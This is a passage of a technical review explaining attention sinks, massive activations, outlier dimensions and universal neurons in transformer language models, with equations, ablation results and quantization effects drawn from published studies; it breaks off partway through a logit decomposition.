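# Attention sinks, massive activations, outlier dimensions and universal neurons in transformer language models

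## Four recurring structures and the parts of a transformer they involve

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Most of these models use the same design, the transformer. Laboratories train them separately, on different data, at different sizes and from different random starting values, yet researchers keep finding the same four unusual structures in them. Many attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is, and this token is called an attention sink. Massive activations are a handful of internal values that grow thousands of times larger than the typical one. Outlier dimensions are a few coordinates that stay large for almost every token. Universal neurons are single neurons that respond to the same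 inputs in one model after another.

The large values make models harder for engineers to compress, because a low-precision copy has to represent a wider range of numbers. Researchers who study how language models compute are interested in the recurrence itself. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) argues that a detailed analysis of one model should hold for others if networks learn the same mechanisms, and that such analysis makes much less sense if they don't. Recurrence alone does not show that findings will generalize, though. Models may also share a structure because their builders copied the same layout, and that structure would disappear if the layout changed.

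### One token's path through the model

The most relevant layout here is that of Meta's Llama models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail because later open models such as Qwen and Mistral borrowed heavily from it. The sizes below are those of the 7-billion-parameter model trained for the paper's experiments.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. An embedding table then supplies a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every later part of the model adds its output. Each of the 4,096 coordinates is a dimension (many papers say "channel"). The model has 32 layers, and a layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. If $h$ is the residual stream at one token and $F$ is any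 one of the 64 blocks, the block makes the update

$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)).$$

In the pre-norm arrangement, each block takes a normalized copy of the residual stream as input and adds its raw output to the original. The older post-norm arrangement normalizes the sum after the addition. Under pre-norm, nothing rescales the stream between blocks, so the vector at any depth is the embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far. If an early block adds 2,000 to one dimension, the 2,000 stays there until some later block adds roughly −2,000.

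RMSNorm divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each dimension by a learned number, the gain $g$:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = g \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A single very large entry makes this operation shrink all the others. With the gain at 1, a vector of 4,096 ones has a root mean square of 1 and comes out unchanged. If one entry is replaced with 2,000, the root mean square rises to about 31, the large entry comes out at about 64 (the square root of 4,096, which no entry can exceed), and the others shrink to about 0.03. Two tokens that share the same giant entry therefore come out nearly identical, even if their other entries are quite different. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, but a giant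 entry has much the same effect there.

Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. The block has 32 heads that work side by side, each in a space of 128 dimensions. For every token $t$ a head multiplies the normalized vector by three learned matrices and obtains a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The match between the query at $t$ and the key at an earlier token $j$ determines how much of the value at $j$ the head takes:

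$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} A_{t,j}\, v_j.$$

The expression on the left is the softmax function. The sums stop at $t$ because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Llama models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the match between them can reflect the distance between tokens. The block concatenates the outputs $o_t$ of all heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

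The denominator makes the weights $A_{t,1}, \dots, A_{t,t}$ sum to one, so a head must distribute a full unit of attention even when nothing earlier in the text helps the prediction. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, gives this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of why sinks exist. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1 in every head, and it is the only token that every other token can attend to.

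The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the SwiGLU form that Llama uses, with $x$ for the normalized vector, it computes

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big).$$

The matrices $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the 4,096 numbers into 11,008. The block applies SiLU, the function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, to the output of $W_{\text{gate}}$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It then multiplies the result entry by entry with the output of $W_{\text{up}}$, and $W_{\text{down}}$ turns the product back into 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. Both factors come from the same vector, so their product can grow with the square of the input, and the largest values in many models start this way.

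A neuron is one of the 11,008 entries in the middle of that computation. Its input weights, one row each of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, determine which inputs activate it. Its output weights, one column of $W_{\text{down}}$, determine what it adds to the residual stream when active. GPT-2 neurons are simpler, with a single row of input weights, an offset and a smooth threshold function.

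After the last block, the model normalizes the residual stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If something lengthens the residual stream without changing the part that the unembedding matrix maps to logits, the final normalization shrinks all the logits by the same factor. The ranking of tokens stays the same, but the probabilities become flatter, so the model is less confident.

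### Attention sinks and the sink ratio

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant content. Su and colleagues stress that this mismatch distinguishes a sink from a token that receives heavy attention because it is relevant. For example, a head may put 90% of its weight on a name three sentences back because the prediction requires that name. The sink is usually the first token, but in some models periods, line breaks or words such as "and" and "of" also act as sinks.

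Attention weights also exaggerate how much a sink contributes. A head multiplies each token's value vector by its attention weight and sums the results. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's value vectors have much smaller norms than those of other tokens, so a head can place nearly all its weight on the first token and add very little to the residual stream.

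To compare models one needs a number, and most of the experimental work uses some version of the sink ratio that Gu and colleagues introduced. For each head, average the attention that the tokens of a text give to the first one:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1},$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. The sink ratio is the share of all heads in the model for which $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold, typically 0.3. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything within reach would have an $\alpha$ of about 0.07 on a text of 64 tokens, so the threshold is some four times what indifference would give.

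The 0.3 threshold is a convention; Gu and colleagues write that there is no principled way to choose the best one. They found that the ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, more steeply for strict thresholds. They settled on 0.3 as strict but not too sensitive to length, and advise fixing the length, for instance at 64 tokens. Sun and colleagues (2026) keep both numbers but count a head if any position in the first half of the text passes the threshold, so a head whose sink is a period early in the text also counts. A ratio of 46% may therefore mean somewhat different things in the two papers. It is much safer to compare models measured the same way within one paper.

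### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

People often confuse massive activations with outlier dimensions. The residual streams of a text at one layer form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each dimension, and each cell holds one number, called an activation. A massive activation is a single extreme value in this grid, while an outlier dimension is a column with large values for nearly every token.

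*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of the grid. The paper describes this definition as loose, but the activations that meet it are not borderline. For a short sentence in Llama 2 7B, at most four of the grid's roughly 40,000 activations qualify. They lie in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break, and the largest is around 2,600, while the median is 0.2. In Llama 2 13B, they lie in dimensions 2100 and 4743, and only at the first token. The pattern of a few fixed dimensions and a few predictable tokens recurs across models, but the dimension numbers differ.

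Definitions of outlier dimensions vary more. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) mean a few fixed dimensions with persistently large activations across most tokens. They call these "residual sinks" because they found that their effect resembles that of an attention sink. A large entry makes RMSNorm shrink the other entries of the vector, much as a large weight on a sink token leaves less of the softmax total for the other tokens. An older test, from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), requires a dimension to exceed 6.0 in more than a quarter of the layers and for more than 6% of the tokens, in over 90 texts out of 100. Because the 6% threshold is far below most tokens, this test can admit dimensions that Qiu, Huang and colleagues would not call residual sinks.

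Using the older test, Sun and colleagues (2024) found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations. This is good evidence that the two structures are distinct, but they can occur in the same dimension. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, Qiu and colleagues found that the value in dimension 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also large at most other tokens.

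Papers do not always distinguish massive activations from outlier dimensions. The 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues, in its review of earlier work, traces the discovery of massive activations to the outlier features of Dettmers and colleagues, although the 2024 study had carefully separated the two. The confusion matters when someone claims to have trained a model "without outliers", because Qiu and colleagues describe released models that have no prominent massive activations but still have outlier dimensions.

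### Universal neurons

Universal neurons are neurons that do the same job in different networks. "Universal" can also describe networks that produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, or hold the same information internally. Neuron 500 in one model has no special relation to neuron 500 in another, so researchers have to match neurons by their activity.

Gurnee and colleagues did this for GPT-2 models that shared architecture and training data and differed only in random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights. They ran five such models on 100 million tokens. For each neuron $i$ in the first model they computed its correlation $\rho_{i,j}$ with every neuron $j$ in another model $m$ and kept the highest. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will match fairly well whatever happens, and two layers might hold the same information spread over their neurons in different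 mixtures. They therefore calculated a baseline $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}$ in which a random matrix blends the neurons of each layer in the second model, which approximately keeps the layer's information and destroys whatever was special about single neurons. The excess correlation is the difference, averaged over the set $M$ of the four other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}\right).$$

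A neuron with an excess above 0.5 counts as universal. Between 1% and 5% of neurons meet this threshold, depending on the model, and this threshold is also arbitrary. The models compared differ only in their random seed, which is about the smallest change one can make to a training run. The experiment was meant to show the most similarity one could expect when data or architecture change as well.

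Other researchers look for neurons with the same effect on the output, whether or not their activity matches. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such types near the end of the model. Token-frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in the training text. Entropy neurons use the final normalization, as described above, to change the model's confidence with little direct effect on which token it ranks highest.

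### Three meanings of "artifact"

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict each other on whether these structures are "artifacts", but much of the conflict arises because they use the word in different senses. Sun and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and massive activations occur together largely as "an architectural artifact of modern Transformer design". Qiu and colleagues conclude that outliers are "not mere artifacts" and have functional roles.

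In the first paper, an artifact is a structure that depends on a replaceable design choice. The test is to train another model with only that choice changed and see whether the structure still appears. In the second paper, an artifact would be a by-product that has no function in the model. The direct test is to remove the structure from a trained model and measure the damage. The same structure can easily count as an artifact under one test but not the other.

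In a 2024 study, Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error on ordinary text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and mean accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing an equal number of ordinary activations did no harm. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their average values over 100 texts, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these activations having a large constant value, and their small variations from text to text hardly matter. However, models that the same researchers trained with extra learned keys and values in the attention mechanism did not develop massive activations.

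The structure is thus an artifact of design, but the models that have it depend on it. During training, all the other weights adjust to a constant that is always present, and they stop working without it. The collapse of a trained model when the structure is removed is therefore weak evidence about whether a differently built model would need it.

An artifact in the third sense is produced by the method of measurement, most obviously by the choice of threshold. Su and colleagues give an alternative test that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives is more than some large multiple of the average, for example 1,000 times. The attention each token gives sums to one, so the average total received is also one, and no token can receive more than the number of tokens in the text. With a multiple of 1,000, this test would find no sinks in a 64-token text in any model, even those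 where nearly every head has one by the usual ratio.

Measurement can also hide a structure. A common way to judge what a late neuron does is to multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix and see which logits move. Entropy neurons barely move any, so they appear to do little. Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activity of single neurons with its average and measured the damage twice, once with the final normalization free to respond and once with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale made little difference for randomly chosen neurons but greatly reduced the damage for entropy neurons, because most of their influence passes through the final normalization, which the common method leaves out.

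## Surveys of trained models: attention sinks and massive activations

The most direct evidence about these structures comes from running text through trained models, without changing their weights, and recording the attention weights and residual streams. Researchers saw signs of sinks this way years before the term existed. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found in *What Does BERT Look At?* that attention in BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, tends to concentrate on the marker that separates sentences. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, which studies transformers that process an image as a grid of patches. A few patches have vectors of unusually large norm and stand out in the attention maps. Su and colleagues describe the sinks in such models as background patches that carry little information.

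### Massive activations in 25 models

Sun and colleagues (2024) examined 25 language models from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi, MPT, Falcon, OPT and GPT-2 families. They recorded the residual stream after every layer on 100 texts of 4,096 tokens to locate the massive activations.

The largest activation values vary widely between models and do not simply grow with model size. In Llama 2, the maximum is about 1,260 in the 13-billion-parameter model, roughly twice that in the 7-billion model, and over 15,000 in the 70-billion model. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses only a few of its alternative feed-forward networks for each token, has a maximum of 7,100 and a median of 0.3.

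Within one model, the values vary little from text to text. The largest activation in Llama 2 7B has a mean of 2,557 across the 100 texts and a standard deviation of 141. In Llama 2 13B, the standard deviation is about 1% of the mean. By contrast, an activation near the median varies by more than its average size.

Sun and colleagues sort the models into three groups by the tokens at which massive activations appear:

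- **First token only:** Llama 2 13B, MPT and GPT-2.
- **First token and the first period or line break:** Llama 2 7B and its chat version.
- **First token, delimiters such as commas, and words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of":** Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon 40B and Phi-2.

Even the three sizes of Llama 2 fall into three different groups. The first token is the only one on which all three have massive activations. In Llama 2 70B, massive activations also appear on the digits "0" and "2", but only in certain contexts, such as dates.

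The tokens with massive activations are also the ones that attract attention. In Llama 2 7B, the massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards most of the attention goes to the two tokens that have them. Before the softmax, the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative and the scores for these two are slightly positive, which is enough to give them most of the weight. The same concentration appears in Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-2. The timing suggests a link between massive activations and attention concentration, but a third factor that produced both would result in much the same timing.

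### Attention sinks from 14 million parameters upwards

Gu and colleagues measured the sink ratio in about thirty released models. For four of them they also replaced ordinary text with random tokens, and with one random token repeated over and over:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
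| Llama 2 7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 heads, so on ordinary text only about ten of them fall short of the threshold. The share of heads that reach it is similar across 17 domains, including legal documents, program code and e-mail, and most heads still reach it when the text is gibberish.

The zeros in the last column follow from how these models represent position. Llama and Mistral models rotate queries and keys but add nothing to the embedding, so if all tokens are the same, every position starts with the same vector. A head that averages identical value vectors gets that same vector back whatever weights it uses, so every position remains identical to the first through all the layers. All positions then have massive activations, and the first token no longer stands out. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, which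 keeps its first token distinct.

Sinks appear even in Pythia-14M, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters as Llama 2 7B. It is less clear whether they strengthen with size, because the paper's main text reports this trend only for the Pythia family, while its appendix reports it within model families generally. A stronger sink is not a sign of a better model. At similar sizes, OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models but comparable accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning.

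Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant, changes attention sinks little in most of these models. The sink ratio falls from 97.5% to 88.3% in Mistral 7B and moves by less than a percentage point in three Llama models. Sun and colleagues (2024) report that massive activations also mostly keep their values and positions, although Mixtral-8x7B loses the ones on line breaks. Both structures must therefore arise during the original training.

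The survey includes Jamba, which uses attention in only 4 of its 32 layers. The rest use Mamba, a different mechanism for carrying information through the text. Jamba's attention layers still have a sink ratio of about 88%.

### Rise, plateau and fall across depth

Sun and colleagues (2026) list five properties of massive activations that recur across models and prompts:

1. They appear only in the middle layers.
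2. They appear in only a few dimensions.
3. The affected dimensions spike together.
4. The values in those dimensions keep almost fixed ratios to one another.
5. They appear at only a few tokens.

The 2024 figures show the fourth property. The four massive activations in the Llama 2 7B example have magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. If the two larger values belong to one token and the two smaller values to the other, the ratio within each pair is about 1.7, even though one token's values are more than three times the other's.

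The first property reflects a regular pattern across depth. One or two early blocks, known as step-up layers, write huge values into the residual stream. Middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same dimensions, so the early values persist almost unchanged. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the early values by writing values of similar size and opposite sign.

The layers in the table are converted from the paper's block numbers. The Llama 3 8B entry for the rise comes from Gu and colleagues, who found that the first token's vector is already much longer than the others after layer 2. The last column gives the share of vocabulary tokens that trigger a massive activation when they come first.

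| Model | Layers | Rise | Fall | Vocabulary that triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 | 99.65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39–40 | 99.65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | by 2 | 32 | 99.77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4–5 | 27–28 | 98.40% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45–48 | 98.40% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35–36 | 99.93% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 | 99.93% |

In all seven models, massive activations rise within the first fifth of the layers and fall within the last four layers. For Llama 2 7B and 13B, the layers where they rise match those in the 2024 study. Feed-forward blocks introduce the massive activations, but attention blocks often help remove them. In Qwen3 14B, the last layer's attention block removes them on its own.

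To get the vocabulary figures, the researchers placed each item of a model's vocabulary in the first position and checked whether it triggered a massive activation. In Llama 2 7B, only 113 of 32,000 items failed to trigger one. The items that did trigger one rarely do so later in a text, so position matters far more than meaning. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings stayed close to their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them.

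This survey covers almost every possible first token, but only in Llama and Qwen models. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports cases, including some in Mistral 7B, in which the first token triggers neither a massive activation nor a sink. A massive activation always appeared when the text began with the beginning-of-text marker, a special token that many models expect at the start of every input. Perhaps only some first tokens trigger massive activations and sinks in Mistral 7B, which might also explain why its sink ratio drops so much on random tokens.

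### Models that break the pattern

The beginning-of-text marker matters a great deal in some models. The 2024 study left it out by default. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) object in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that this may not match how most models are trained and used. They applied the same definition of a massive activation to 18 models, with and without the marker.

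They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, although its predecessor OLMo 7B has them. Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B have them only when the text begins with the marker. An ordinary first word is evidently not enough to produce them in these models, so the vocabulary result for Llama and Qwen does not hold for every family. Gemma 3 models have massive activations with or without the marker, but much smaller ones without it.

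Not all models show the plateau either. In Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma 3 models, the largest values keep growing with depth, and in Gemma 3 they exceed the limit of a common 16-bit number format, about 65,500. In Falcon 2 11B the largest values rise in several steps, and in Gemma 7B they spike at the last layer. Owen and colleagues suspect that normalization explains the steady growth, because the models that show it normalize each block's output as well as its input.

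In Falcon 7B and two of the Gemma 3 models, massive activations occur on words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which is also hard to reconcile with the idea that they occur mainly on tokens with little meaning.

Two of the original observations still held in this wider set of models. Wherever massive activations occur, there are very few of them, and they lie in very few dimensions.

### Shared recipes and shared ancestry

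Counting models overstates the evidence for recurrence because many of the models are related. A chat model inherits its weights from a base model, so the two are hardly separate cases. Other links are less obvious. Sun and colleagues (2024) noticed that Mistral 7B and Mixtral-8x7B both have massive activations in dimension 2070, and took this unusual match as a sign that Mixtral may have started from Mistral's weights.

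The seven models in the 2026 tables come from two developers who trained them on different data, so the pattern does not depend on one company's data or one random seed. But all seven use essentially the layout that Llama made popular, so together they provide little more evidence than one model would about which design choices matter.

Surveys can still show that some design choices are not necessary. If two models both have massive activations but differ in some component, neither version of that component is necessary for them. GPT-2, OPT, Phi-2 and the Falcon models have massive activations without the gated feed-forward block that Llama uses, and GPT-2 has them with LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. Jamba has attention sinks even though most of its layers contain no attention. Sun and colleagues (2024) also found massive activations in image models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families, at patches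 that varied from image to image, so a fixed first token is not necessary. They found none in a model from the MAE family.

Comparing models this way cannot rule out causes that all the affected models share, most obviously softmax attention and the residual stream. These features vary little across models, apart from a few recent ones built to avoid sinks. Even informative exceptions are hard to interpret. OLMo 2 7B differs from OLMo 7B, for example, but successive generations of a model tend to differ in both data and design, and a survey cannot separate their effects.

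Showing that a structure is widespread does not explain how it forms. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, call massive activations pervasive but say that how a token develops them is poorly understood.

The function of massive activations is just as hard to infer from observation. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero, some models collapsed and others barely changed, and the researchers found no clear way to tell the two groups apart. The best clue was a weak tendency for models to degrade more if their massive activations rose sharply, stayed flat and then fell sharply across layers. Gemma 7B, which had the worst collapse, does not have that profile.

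## Surveys of trained models: outlier dimensions and word frequency

Researchers studied outlier dimensions for several years before massive activations had a name, and the first detailed studies were of BERT. BERT learns to predict masked words. It is a post-norm model, so the output of a LayerNorm at the end of each layer becomes the residual stream. This LayerNorm learns a scaling factor and a bias for each dimension, and if both are zero, the dimension is zero for every token.

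### Disabling 48 of BERT's parameters

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for dimensions in which both numbers lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, only two of the 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in these dimensions.

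The researchers then set the scaling factor and bias of both dimensions to zero in all 12 layers, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. The loss on masked words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing 48 randomly chosen parameters of the same kind raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT, the same operation raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. In versions of BERT fine-tuned for particular tasks, the score on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.1 to 56.2, and the score on a sentence-similarity test fell from 88.8 to 44.7.

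The damage evidently depends on the same dimension being large in layer after layer, not just on the size of the parameters. When the researchers instead disabled the 24 largest scaling factors in BERT-base, wherever they were, along with the matching biases, the loss rose only to 2.74. Disabling the two dimensions in the last layer alone did little harm.

GPT-2, the one pre-norm model in the study, was less sensitive. Disabling its most important dimension raised its loss from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six at once multiplied its perplexity by more than 300.

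When the researchers disabled the two dimensions before fine-tuning, BERT largely recovered, and no task lost more than 2.9 points. As with massive activations, the trained model relies on these dimensions but can learn to work without them. Zeroing a dimension removes both its usual value and its variation from token to token, so the experiment does not show which of these properties BERT needed.

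The positions of outlier dimensions vary between models. Kovaleva and colleagues noticed that two published copies of BERT-base have them in different places, and a third BERT-base, trained from another random seed, has them at dimensions 218 and 674.

### The frequency of the token being read

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated these ablations. They also ran text through BERT-base and compared the size of each outlier dimension at a token with how often that token occurs in the training text. The correlation was much higher for the two outlier dimensions, 381 and 308, than for random dimensions. For dimension 381, the correlation peaks in the middle layers, and disabling the dimension does the most harm in layers 4 to 6. For dimension 308, the correlation is strongest in the early layers, but disabling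 the dimension does the most harm near the end of the model. Frequency therefore seems to explain the importance of dimension 381 better than that of dimension 308. RoBERTa also has one dimension of each type.

BERT attends heavily to separators and punctuation, an early sign of attention sinks that appears as vertical stripes in a plot of the attention weights. The stripes disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues disabled the outlier dimensions, so outlier dimensions and sinks were already linked in 2022.

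To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, the researchers trained three smaller BERT models from the same initial weights on text prepared in different ways. The table gives each model's MNLI accuracy before and after they disabled the outlier dimension whose removal did the most damage.

| Training text | Intact | Disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
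| Separator only at the end of each 256-token chunk | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many frequent tokens swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The third model supports the frequency account, because with flatter token frequencies it had no very damaging outlier. But the swaps also garbled the text and made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could be part of the reason. The second model is harder to explain. It saw roughly a tenth as many separators, yet it depended far more on its outlier dimension. The researchers suggest that it did so because it had only one such dimension, but this is a guess, since each condition had a single training run.

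They conclude that the cause is the skewed frequency of tokens in text, not the transformer architecture itself. Their evidence is that they found no outliers in protein and audio models, which have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 items. But they did find outliers in an image classifier, whose accuracy on a 100-class test fell from 92.5% to 84.9% when they disabled two dimensions. Image patches don't come from a vocabulary, so word frequency can't explain these outliers, though common backgrounds might produce a similar skew.

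### Why outlier dimensions break 8-bit arithmetic

Outlier dimensions became a practical problem when engineers tried to run large models in 8-bit arithmetic, which halves the memory that 16-bit numbers need. The simplest method scales all the values in a grid so that the largest becomes 127 and then rounds each to a whole number:

$$x_{\text{8-bit}} = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,x}{\max |x|}\right).$$

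Suppose the largest value is 3.5. One step on the 8-bit scale is then about 0.028, so a value of 0.2 becomes 7, which converts back to 0.19. If one outlier raises the largest value to 60, a step is 0.47, and everything below about 0.24, including the 0.2, rounds to zero. *Theory-optimal Quantization Based on Flatness* (2026) shows with a formal bound that the maximum rounding error for ordinary values grows in proportion to the outlier.

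These numbers are realistic. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary dimensions usually stay within ±3.5, while the most common outlier dimension in a 13-billion-parameter model has a typical value of about −58. With one scale for the whole grid, 8-bit arithmetic raised that model's perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, worse than the 14.59 of an 8-bit model half its size.

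A separate scale for each token hardly helps, because most tokens have a large value in the same dimension. A separate scale for each dimension would help, but matrix multiplication sums over dimensions, so the different scales can't be undone afterwards. Dettmers and colleagues instead used 16-bit arithmetic for dimensions with any value of 6 or more, and 8-bit arithmetic for the rest, which contain over 99.9% of the values. This returned perplexity to 12.45.

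They also zeroed the outlier dimensions, at most seven per model. This raised perplexity by 600–1,000% and cut the average weight that attention gives its top token from about 40% to about 20%. Zeroing seven random dimensions raised perplexity by 0.1%.

### Model size and training recipe

The best-known claim in *LLM.int8()* is that outlier dimensions spread suddenly once a model passes about 6.7 billion parameters. Between the 6-billion and 6.7-billion models, the share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100% and the share of tokens from 28% to 75%. But the smaller model is GPT-J, from the research group EleutherAI, and the larger one is from Meta, so they differ in far more than size. The next smaller model in Meta's series has 2.7 billion parameters, and the change could have been gradual across that wide gap. Dettmers and colleagues also report that the growth looks smooth when plotted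 against perplexity instead of size.

Direct evidence against a size threshold came a year later. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, trained 6-billion-parameter models with one architecture and varied only the training recipe. Converting the models to 8-bit form lowered average accuracy by 0.09% with strong weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, and by 1.36% with weak weight decay. Training in fp16, a 16-bit number format with a narrower range than bf16, also made the drop larger, and the worst combination of training choices lowered accuracy by 1.73%.

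They then used the best recipe to train a model with 52 billion parameters, which scored 77.31% in 16-bit form and 77.39% in 8-bit form. The test from *LLM.int8()* found no outlier dimensions in any of their 6-billion-parameter or fully trained models. Meta's OPT-66B, which is similar in size to the largest, loses about 42% of its accuracy on three of the same tasks when converted to 8-bit form. Size alone therefore does not produce these outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) avoided large outliers at 7 billion parameters by changing the architecture.

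The controlled comparison shows that large models can avoid the problem, but it does not establish what caused it in OPT. Even the worst recipe in the comparison lost under 2%, far less than OPT's 42%.

A model that converts successfully to 8-bit can still have outliers. Ahmadian and colleagues used a threshold that adapts to each token and counted 55 outlier dimensions in their 410-million-parameter model, which converts to 8-bit with little loss. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) likewise found that common outlier measures, such as the ratio of the maximum to the median, do not predict accuracy after conversion.

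### A default towards frequent tokens

The studies covered so far ablate outlier dimensions throughout the model. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied only the last layer, whose output is used to predict the next token. They gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words from Wikipedia and compared each model's top prediction with the token that actually followed.

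They ranked the absolute values of all last-layer activations across all passages. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median value falls in the top 1% of that ranking, so it must be extreme for at least half of the inputs. Each model has between 4 and 38 such dimensions, out of several thousand. Most of them are not outliers in earlier layers.

The table shows the effect of setting these dimensions to zero. The last two columns give the number of different tokens the model predicted over the 50,000 passages.

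| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, zeroed | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
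| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, zeroing the outlier dimensions lowered accuracy and made predictions more varied, because the models predicted common tokens less often and rare ones more often.

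The reverse experiment zeroed everything except the outlier dimensions. These few dozen dimensions were enough to make the model predict common words. Pythia-12B predicted only 195 different tokens across the 50,000 passages, and predicted "the" for 15,272 of them. Its accuracy was 4.7%, while keeping an equal number of random dimensions instead gave less than 0.1%.

### How one dimension raises many logits

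The unembedding matrix has a row for each token $t$ in the vocabulary and a column for each dimension. If $h$ is the vector that enters this matrix and $i$ is an outlier dimension, the logit of token $t$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{logit}_t = h_i\,u_{t,i} + \sum_{j \neq i} h_j\,u_{t,j}.$$

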